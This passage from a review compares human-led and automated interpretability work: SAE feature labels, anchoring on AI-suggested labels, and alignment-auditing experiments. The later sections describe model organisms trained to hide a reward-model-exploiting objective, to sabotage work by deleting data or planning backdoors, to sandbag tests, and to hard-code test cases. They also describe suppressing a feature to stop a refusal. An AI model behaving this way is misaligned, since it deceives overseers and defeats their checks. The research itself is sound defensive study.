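Another bias works in the opposite direction because the tool deliberately shows experts ambiguous cases. This makes the reference set harder than the SAE as a whole, so the spread diagnoses may be better on ordinary features than the measured 0.23 to 0.29, though how much better is unknown.

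One member of the team that defined the categories settled the reference answers, with access to a language model's reasons. A high score therefore means agreement with this researcher, which is useful to know but doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. With three experts and one SAE, the differences between individuals (0.37 to 0.41) are not enough to tell who works best.

The best-supported finding is that noisy activation was the main source of failures. At the end of all three sessions, it accounted for 43 to 46 percent of all features. Those exact percentages deserve little trust, because the classifier made nearly all of the diagnoses and the default score threshold was chosen partly to split the features into two groups of similar size. But the experts also diagnosed noisy activation in 61 of the 81 failures they examined by hand in the third stage. For this SAE, rewriting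 the labels would therefore probably fix only a minority of the bad ones.

### Reading the machine's summary first

In the second stage, the first and third experts looked for a pattern in the activating examples before reading the explainers' shared phrases. The second expert read the phrases first and later reversed three judgments, while the other two reversed none.

One of the three was feature 10361, for which the explainers agreed on "missing". The second expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. A closer look in the third stage revealed paraphrases such as "citation omitted", so the labels were right. The summary had apparently narrowed the expert's search. Kim and colleagues interpret the reversals as anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first sways later judgment, and recommend that tools make users examine the evidence before showing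 them a consensus.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. An expert who reverses a judgment has caught an error, and the experts who reversed none may have left their own errors uncorrected. The second expert's hand-made diagnoses agreed slightly better with the reference answers than the others' did. This expert was also the fastest in the second and third stages, so reading the summary first may save time.

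The design could also reveal anchoring in only one direction. Only features whose labels an expert rejected were reviewed again in the third stage. If a plausible summary persuaded an expert to accept a bad label, which is the more worrying case, no reversal would expose it. In the first stage, the tool also puts the best-scoring label above the examples as an "initial interpretive anchor", so no expert read them without a suggested label.

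### Filtering

Applying people's judgments of a few cases to many others saves reading, but it also repeats any error in those judgments. Researchers can instead have a program rank the items and read only the top ones, as Patel and colleagues did when they read 10 of 1,000 graphs. The errors are then concentrated in the items that nobody reads. Docent users save reading in a similar way when they approve an analysis plan, because they read the method but leave most of the results unread.

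A clear example of a filter is SAEfarer, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The user picks a type of mistake, such as calling a science article business news, and the tool ranks each feature by

(articles that activate it and have this mistake) / (articles that activate it)

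Five PhD students each explored the model for 30 minutes. At 0.8 minutes per feature, each had time for about 38 features, or 0.6 percent of the total, so the ranking largely determines which features a user sees.

Errors in the dataset can distort the ranking. Some students found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, and wondered whether the dataset had the wrong topic for those articles. They couldn't tell, because the tool displayed only snippets. A ranking by mistakes will also put a feature near the bottom if it leads the model to the right answer for a bad reason, such as recognizing a sports reporter's name. To find such a feature, the user would have to rank by correct predictions and check whether the model was right for a good reason.

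A language model often selects which parts of a transcript a person checks. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, which would take over three hours to read at ordinary speed. So Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages where each run might have gone wrong, and a person checked every proposal against the transcript. The annotators could move an error to an earlier step or reject a proposal. But only one annotator reviewed each case, so there was no second reading to show how often annotators missed errors that Claude hadn't proposed.

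*Failure as a Process* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which saves less human attention. It covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed the complete record of every failed run before settling the answers. Claude's drafts therefore saved people more writing than reading. At the pace of the experts hired by In and colleagues, one person would need nearly 1,000 hours to read 63,000 steps.

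The two reviewers agreed well, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. The experts who marked failures without any suggestions agreed much less. This may be partly because their task was different and probably vaguer, but the reviewers also started from the same draft, which could have raised their agreement regardless of what was in the transcript.

### Sampling

A researcher who only needs to know how good a set of feature descriptions is overall can read a sample. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 descriptions, chosen to cover different layers and low, middle and high automatic scores. They agreed on whether a description was plausible in 37 of 40 cases. Rating a sample can show whether the automatic scores track human opinion, but it doesn't correct the descriptions outside the sample, and it easily misses rare problems.

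Rare concepts make random sampling especially wasteful. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to measure how well labels for neurons in image models matched the neurons' activations across 50,000 pictures. If 50 of the pictures show a lizard, a random sample of 90 has only a 9 percent chance of including even one. They therefore used a cheap image model, SigLIP, to guess where each concept appears, and chose pictures with a probability q roughly proportional to the size of

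activation × SigLIP's guess

after centering both on their averages. To correct for the uneven selection, they weighted each picture by p/q, where p is its chance under random sampling. This gave about the same accuracy with a thirtieth of the human ratings.

The raters, recruited online, were wrong about 13 percent of the time. For a rare concept this is disastrous. One rater going through all 50,000 pictures would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 lizards and wrongly mark about 6,500 other pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the ratings with SigLIP's guess. If two raters both say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

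π(1 − η)² / (π(1 − η)² + (1 − π)η²)

where η is the error rate of 0.13 and π is the probability that SigLIP gave beforehand. This cut the number of ratings by roughly another factor of five. The estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 labels fell from $108,000 to $720.

Much of the saving comes from relying on SigLIP. When SigLIP gives a picture the lowest probability allowed, 0.001, the formula puts the chance that the concept is there at about 4 percent, even after both raters say yes. A concept that SigLIP can't recognize will therefore look absent even if people see it. The labeling method that came out best also used SigLIP to write its labels, so the comparison may have favored it. It still came first when the researchers replaced SigLIP's probabilities with the same low value for every picture, scoring 0.178 against 0.158 for the runner-up on one model and 0.151 against 0.123 on the other.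 This doesn't rule out bias, because SigLIP had still chosen the pictures.

Random samples are inefficient, but they are a good check on filtering and spreading because no model influences what people read. The first expert in the *DECODE* study asked for a random selection of the diagnoses that the classifier had spread with confidence. Reviewing 200 features at two minutes each would take less than seven hours and would show the share of wrong diagnoses to within about seven percentage points. The check would be much weaker for rare categories. If the third expert's total for missed context is about right, a sample of 200 would contain only about seven features in that category.

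## How tools and users bias what is found

Reading more features or transcripts averages out careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct an error that the tool or the user makes every time. Such errors can come from the examples a display shows first, the labels a model suggests, the idea a user hopes to confirm, and limits on what anyone can search for.

### Convincing examples from random directions

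Displays usually start with the passages that most strongly activate a feature, and people infer the feature's meaning from those. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this habit on BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four text collections through the model and listed the ten that most strongly activated each last-layer neuron they studied.

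Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning, but that meaning changed with the source of the text. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about what songs mean. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. A researcher who used only the Quora questions or only the Wikipedia passages would have labeled the neuron confidently and missed the other patterns.

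Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how much such patterns reveal about a neuron. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences came from a random direction in BERT's activations instead of a neuron.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
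|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found few patterns in the random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept if random directions produce patterns just as often. With samples this small, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 points either way.

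This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one topic form a cluster. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from a few clusters at the edge, so they will have something in common. Each text collection occupies its own region, so a different cluster is at the edge in each collection. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

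Some patterns did carry over from one text collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend in 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23 percent in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6 percent showed the same trend in both, compared with the roughly 3 percent expected if the two collections were unrelated. BERT's neurons therefore seem to represent some general concepts, but one collection is not enough to identify them.

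SAE features may do better than BERT's neurons, because SAE training makes them fire rarely. But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the BERT result as a warning that still applies. It adds that a label score can be repeatable and can distinguish one SAE from another without showing that either has found real features.

Researchers still rely on top activating examples. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that predicts from an agent's activations whether it needs to use a tool. A classifier on the raw activations predicted this more accurately, but they preferred SAE features because people can inspect them by name. A language model wrote those names from top activating examples, the kind of evidence that misled people about BERT.

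Showing examples from the whole range of activation, instead of only the top examples, can improve a label or make it worse. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a label based on the whole range scored 0.93 on detection for one feature, compared with 0.74 for a label based on top examples. For another feature, whose pattern was clearer in the top examples, the label based on the whole range scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the label based on top examples. A tool could display both kinds of examples, and users could treat a conflict between them as a reason to investigate.

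Changing the text collection is a better-supported remedy, since it exposed the problem with neuron 221. Controls also help. A researcher could ask a colleague to mix pages for random directions in with those for real features, and then count how many of the random directions also get a confident label.

These remedies assume that nobody designed the model to mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that someone can build an image network in which the natural images that most strongly activate a unit give a false impression of what the unit does. Looking at more top examples is unlikely to help a researcher who suspects tampering.

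### Judging after a model has suggested an answer

The best evidence on suggested labels comes from research on interviews and public conversations, where the task resembles labeling agent transcripts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 quotes about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels. Five people read each quote in each condition.

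One group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list under the quote, as the same list with a notice that it came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that a majority chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
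| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labeled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows compare the unaided group with the group that saw a plain list. A researcher using the unaided labels would conclude that few people mentioned data when explaining their vaccination decisions. With the assisted labels, data would tie for the second most common personal motive.

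The assisted groups were slower than the unaided group, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions, but they reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the unaided group, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the shift. The notice about AI made little difference, which is evidence against relying on disclosure as a remedy.

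Some of the shift may have been an improvement, since the task is subjective and GPT-4's suggestions could have included themes that people had overlooked. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama's suggestions, people moved toward Llama's labels, and Llama's F1 also reached 0.79. Each group may have copied its own model, or both may have moved toward the same better answer. Comparing the two assisted groups would help distinguish these explanations.

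Either way, the assisted labels are unsuitable for measuring the model's accuracy. GPT-4's F1 rose by 0.32 although its answers hadn't changed. The same inflation could happen when people check a transcript judge after seeing its verdicts. A judge with many false positives might appear accurate because the reviewers accepted them.

A model's suggestions can also sway experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model on 43.9 percent of topic labels when they worked alone and 71.5 percent when they saw its suggestions.

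An older study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), is more reassuring. Its two groups of students accepted 73 and 68 percent of a model's suggestions in the first round and 72 and 69 percent in the second, so they didn't become more compliant with practice. But these rates don't measure how much the suggestions influenced the students from the start. The majority in Schroeder's experiment also rejected 13 to 19 percent of GPT-4's labels, and the suggestions still influenced it strongly.

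Showing people the evidence before the label should reduce this influence, but the direct support is weak. In *DECODE*, the expert who read the labels first had to reverse three judgments, which is suggestive at best. Schroeder and colleagues didn't include a group that judged first and saw the suggestions afterwards. Consensus in their study was strongest when the form already had GPT-4's labels highlighted, so a less prominent suggestion may do less harm.

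Having several readers is a good remedy only if they work independently. When five people see the same suggestion, their agreement may just reflect its influence. It takes less work to have people label a random subset unaided and compare those labels with the assisted ones. At 54 seconds per quote, one person could label 200 quotes in three hours. Agent transcripts take much longer, but even a small unaided subset would reveal a shift as large as the one from 40 to over 80 percent.

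### Testing the idea one started with

Researchers choose which prompts to study, when to stop and which results to publish, and each choice can favor the explanation they already like. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues drew their published examples from the roughly a quarter of prompts on which their method gave insight. They call these examples "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say they simplified the diagrams according to their own judgment.

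The best-known finding in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is that Claude plans its rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before Claude starts the second line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. A reader who saw only the rabbit example could easily conclude that Claude always plans its rhymes.

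Lindsey and colleagues had guessed that Claude would choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. The graph contradicted this guess, and their interventions supported the idea that Claude had planned the rhyme in advance, so the finding was not just people seeing what they expected.

In another case, a successful experiment supported an incomplete explanation. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

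The researchers had already found features that represent reward-model biases. These features were active on the soup question, and suppressing them changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". Someone who expected these features to be responsible could reasonably have stopped there. But the graph showed that their influence was quite weak and that several stronger routes led to "chocolate" without them, including one from features for herbs and other aromatic ingredients. Training had apparently also taught the model to add chocolate to recipes directly.

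Writing down a prediction before steering prevents people from reinterpreting the result afterwards. In the annotation research, Schroeder and colleagues had registered a prediction that suggestions would make people faster, so they had to report that it failed. In the soup case, however, a prediction that the answer would change would have come true. A better prediction would also specify how much of the original preference should remain if another explanation is right. The number-comparison mistake can be tested this way because, under the Bible explanation, only certain pairs should improve.

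Even an exact prediction can come true for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce misleading results. In a toy example, a network copies its input to two units, H1 and H3, and leaves a third, H2, at zero. Its output is

y = 2·H2 + H3

With an input of 1, the units (H1, H2, H3) are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose a researcher thinks that an equal combination of H1 and H2 carries the input. To test this, they set the activation along that direction to the value it would have with an input of 5, which adds 2 to both units. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as predicted. But the output doesn't depend on H1, and H2 is always zero in normal operation, so the intervention changed the output through a route that the network doesn't use.

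*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that the proposed definition of such illusions includes any direction partly made up of changes that don't affect the output. Lowering H2 by 1 and raising H3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so even H3 meets the definition, although it carries the input. The objection is a good reason not to use the definition as an automatic test, but it doesn't make the experiment on H1 and H2 more trustworthy. A researcher could find the mistake in that experiment by checking H1 and H2 separately.

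Control features can reveal a different mistake, which is crediting a label for an effect that almost any intervention would have. In Birardi's experiments, random features often suppressed the original answer more than the labeled groups did. Researchers should choose these controls before seeing any results.

### When a display changes its users' minds

User studies can measure whether a tool improves people's judgment, but many measure only whether people like it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, which the researchers calculated from the model's activations.

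People with the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it had no measurable effect on how often they revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how well they thought they could predict its behavior. They reported more trust in the chatbot than people without the chart (5.60 compared with 5.13).

This is weak evidence of over-trust. The trust difference had a p-value of 0.042 and was one of ten comparisons, and the change in trust from before to after the chat didn't differ between the groups. The clearer problem is that people found the chart very helpful even though its quality varied a lot. For empathy, toxicity and three other traits, the score fairly closely matched the level requested in a test prompt, with an R² between 0.73 and 0.90, but for hallucination the R² was only 0.34.

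In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. It is probably based on a larger study by the same three researchers, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which measured people's judgments. Each of 246 participants chatted with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten minutes without a chart, then for another ten minutes with no chart, a fixed chart, or one that updated after every message.

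For each of six traits, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from its average when it showed the trait. This gave a direction v. Before each reply, they calculated

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message. They rescaled the scores, and participants rated the chatbot on the same traits after the chat. The main measure of error was

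error = √( (1/6) Σ (rating − average score)² )

with the sum over the six traits. Participants with either chart had lower error than those without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. The updating chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32.

The chart displays the same scores that the researchers treat as the right answer, so someone who remembered the updating chart would have a low error even if the scores described the chatbot poorly. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't just copy a number because they had to combine information from the whole conversation, but remembering roughly where the chart had been would have been enough to get a low error. The study is therefore good evidence that people's ratings moved toward the display, but much weaker evidence that they judged the chatbot more accurately.

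One participant ignored the updating chart, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The chatbot's average internal score was −0.38. The researchers count this as a large error, although they acknowledge the replies seemed supportive. Another participant saw a fixed chart that showed mild empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". This person couldn't see the internal score, which had fallen well below zero. The second case suggests that the scores sometimes match what people notice in the text.

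Independent readers could help settle this by rating the conversations without seeing any scores. The researchers could also show some participants a chart with scrambled scores. If those participants' ratings followed the scrambled chart just as closely, anchoring would explain most of the improvement.

The result on overconfidence also needs more support. Participants without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while those with a chart showed no significant increase. A significant change in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

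### What nobody can search for

Users can't correct for evidence a tool never shows them. Both of Neuronpedia's searches start from something the user supplies, so someone must already have thought of the concept. What a search finds also depends on the text used to produce the labels. If a tool had labeled BERT's neuron 221 using only Quora questions, a search for historical dates would not have found it.

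A display with a fixed list of traits is more restrictive. The 2026 chart covers six traits, which Karny and colleagues chose for their relevance to psychological safety and conversational style. They kept the list short to avoid overwhelming people. The 2025 chart included hallucination, but the 2026 chart does not, so it doesn't warn users when the chatbot invents facts.

The updating chart also highlights whichever trait changed most since the previous message. This works well for sudden shifts. But if a chatbot becomes slightly more sycophantic with every reply, the chart might never highlight sycophancy, because another trait may change more each time. Karny and colleagues suggest that future versions describe changes over the whole conversation.

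A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about safety audits, for which they think their method would very likely miss important computations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of hiding a serious problem, and that a search would find the problem a quarter of the time with no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

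(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

so the search has lowered it by only about four percentage points.

Looking at random features can turn up topics that the user would not think to search for, and Neuronpedia has a button for this. If 1 percent of an SAE's features concern such a topic, 100 random features have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reading 100 features would take about 80 minutes at the pace of the *DECODE* experts. Random sampling is impractical for finding a single important feature, because a person would need to read half of an SAE's 16,384 features to have an even chance of finding it, which would take nearly 110 hours.

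In the chocolate model, the features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the topic, which surprised the researchers. An auditor could therefore narrow the search by listing the features that are always active in such conversations and reading those first, without having to guess what the model might be hiding. Lindsey and colleagues consider this promising, but they already knew about the hidden goal when they found the features. A fair test would give the list to people who didn't know the goal and include some models without a hidden goal.

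## Human-led investigations and autonomous agents on the same tasks

The most direct way to learn what a person's choices add is to give people and agents the same task. Researchers have rarely done this, but Anthropic has come close, using models in which it planted a problem.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In early 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained the model described earlier, which exploits reward models' biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. They also taught it to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

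The successful teams relied on SAE features, prompts designed to elicit revealing responses, and searches of the model's training data. The fourth team had only API access, so it could query the model but couldn't see its activations or training data. It may have failed more because of this limited access than because of a lack of skill.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that attempted the same challenge with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

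Three of the four human teams succeeded, a much higher rate than that of either a single agent run or the pooled agents. With so few teams, however, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. People probably did better than a single agent run, but it is unclear whether they did better than the pooled agents.

The pooled result also suggests that the agents had trouble recognizing the right answer. If each run independently succeeds 13 percent of the time, the chance that at least one finds the objective is 43 percent with four runs and 75 percent with ten. Unless Anthropic pooled only about four runs, some correct answers were probably lost when the runs were combined.

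Anthropic found that the agents depended mainly on interpretability tools and on a tool that searches the training data by meaning. The team that failed had neither. The agents may score below 42 percent on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic used this challenge while developing them.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public copy of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting tricks that had sometimes exposed the original almost never worked on the copy. The researchers then read the 20 SAE features that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One useful feature had an ordinary label but fired wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending movies.

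In the original Llama, that feature activates mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on ordinary text wouldn't indicate its role here. But the researchers already knew the objective, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

### Reading past the averages

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of an agent working with and without a person. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts, scored each one, and wrote reports on the models. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

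Bowman classified all five correctly, while Petri's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's scores and summaries for single transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence against the other two saboteurs was lost when Petri combined thousands of these results.

Suppose 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest score 3. The average would be 3.03, too close to 3 for anyone to notice, but a person who opens the highest-scoring transcripts first would see the sabotage almost immediately. Bowman found many of the incriminating examples this way, especially among transcripts that scored high for bizarre behavior.

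Part of this contribution would be easy to automate, since a program could report the ten worst transcripts for each model. Judging whether those transcripts show sabotage or merely erratic behavior would be harder to automate, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues think Petri would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

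The test involved only one auditor and five models, and random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, yet Bowman still missed some evidence. When the researchers later prompted one saboteur with "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert backdoors.

People do much worse when someone is trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three harmless ones. The team also gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the underperforming models, using transcripts, prompts and classifiers that read activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones.

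The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see whether its score jumped. This training always restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The investigators therefore gained more from a simple experiment than from reading the transcripts. No agent played this game, so it doesn't show that an agent would have done better.

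### Giving the tools to agents

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can compare tools over thousands of runs. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

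| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how replies begin, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. In each, a second model writes many varied prompts, runs them, and gives the agent all the results. Without the second model, the agent reached about 35 percent using the same three techniques. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

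Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points.

SAE features helped in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation. On one version of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 when it was given a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance. But with either of two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

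In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The agent saw a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. An experienced programmer might have connected the feature to the cheating, but *AuditBench* didn't include human investigators, so this is a guess.

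The agent was also prone to something like anchoring. After reading Petri's summaries, which focus on high-stakes sabotage, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. With the parameters renamed to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused the error.

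For many such cases, Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behavior. It could also send up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings.

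The tools sometimes helped. In the randomNum case, according to Anthropic, the NLA's text included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. Other outputs were misleading and offset these gains. The text nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behavior. But for edits that mattered, only 0.6 percent of cases included an explicit statement that one caused the other.

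*Agentic-imodels* (2026) argues that interpretability research has spent decades designing for human readers, and that agents need their own tools. This may be right about long, noisy outputs such as SAE feature lists, which Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter in several stages before an agent could use them. It explains the result of Karvonen and colleagues less convincingly, because their agents could read the descriptions, and a person reading them would also have had to guess at causes.

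Investigators normally find causes by steering the model or editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow this because it would have given away the answer. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using these activation-reading tools on their own, but it doesn't cover combining them with experiments, as people did with Monitor and attribution graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats how to make such tools useful to agents as an open question.

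Another approach is to have an agent repeat work experts have already done. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent on six circuit analyses from the research literature and let it design its own experiments. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with the experts', but agreement is hard to interpret when explanations are open-ended, vary from run to run and often have no known right answer. The original analyses were also public, so they may have been in the training data of the agent's language model.

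### Two designs in between

KnowThyself and InterpAgent leave the question to the user and have software choose most of the steps after that.

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant for people who don't want to write code. A language model rephrases the user's question, and a router uses embedding similarity to compare it with descriptions of four modules. Two modules display attention and other internal activity, one measures bias and toxicity, and one answers from research papers. The language model then explains the result.

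In one example, a user asks to see how Llama 2 attends across tokens for the word "she" in a sentence, but doesn't supply one. The assistant writes "Maria went to the library because she needed a book" and displays the attention pattern. Maria is the only person in that sentence, so a researcher who wanted to know whether Llama would pick the right person out of two would have to supply a sentence with two people. Prasai and colleagues report no user study or accuracy figures, so it is unclear how often the assistant picks the right module or explains its output correctly.

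InterpAgent, introduced in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), does much more on its own. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, one agent assembles prompts in Spanish and other languages, records which features fire, and uses statistical tests to find those that fire much more on the Spanish prompts. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps between 0.2 and 4 percent of them.

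A second agent then writes several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts on which the feature should fire and 12 similar ones on which it shouldn't, and runs them through the model. It ranks the labels on seven measures and averages the ranks:

r̄(h) = (1/7) Σₘ rₘ(h)

where rₘ(h) is the rank of label h on measure m. The agent looks at where the best label scored badly, rewrites it, and tests again. For one feature, the first label mentioned "knowledge and understanding expressions" about technology. The rewritten labels correctly added that the text was informal French.

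| Job | KnowThyself | InterpAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | The user | The user, in one request |
| Label | The assistant explains each result | An agent writes and revises competing labels |
| Retrieve | The assistant picks a module and, if needed, the text | An agent searches for features that separate groups of prompts |
| Group | Little or none | A clustering algorithm groups the prompts |
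| Judge the evidence | The assistant interprets; the user can check the display | Seven measures rank the labels; the user can read the log |
| Test by intervention | Not part of the published examples | An agent, on request |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's original label with up to four rewrites. They report that a rewrite beat the original for 79 percent of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four rewrites, one of them would come first 80 percent of the time if all five labels were equally good. With Gemini at one layer, the original won for 20.5 percent of features and the four rewrites for 24.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 20 percent, close to the 20 percent each would get by chance.

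With GPT-4o mini, the original won 37 percent of the time, so it did better than the average rewrite. These win rates are not good evidence that rewriting helps, even though the French example is an improvement. A fairer test would compare the final rewrite with the original, or four rewrites with four fresh first attempts.

The evidence for the search step is better. In a small model built to be easy to interpret, InterpAgent recovered neurons that researchers had previously found by hand. In another test, a user asked InterpAgent to find a feature related to explosives. Strongly suppressing that feature stopped the model from refusing a request about explosives, but the model still refused an unrelated harmful request. This is a single example, but the unrelated request serves as a control, which many steering demonstrations lack.

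InterpAgent users can supply their own hypotheses, run only the search, or switch between the two agents as they go. A user who makes one request and accepts the top label chooses the question but leaves nearly everything else to the agents. The user can check the work afterwards in the log of prompts and scores, much as an analysis plan allows for work on transcripts. Circuit Oracle divides the work in a similar way for attribution graphs.

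### For and against human choice

One argument for keeping people in charge is that they are better at deciding what matters. The best evidence is Bowman's audit, in which the agent had the same transcripts but missed two saboteurs. However, a better summary might have removed most of the difference. If so, people may be needed less as agents improve, although someone would still have to notice when a summary was inadequate.

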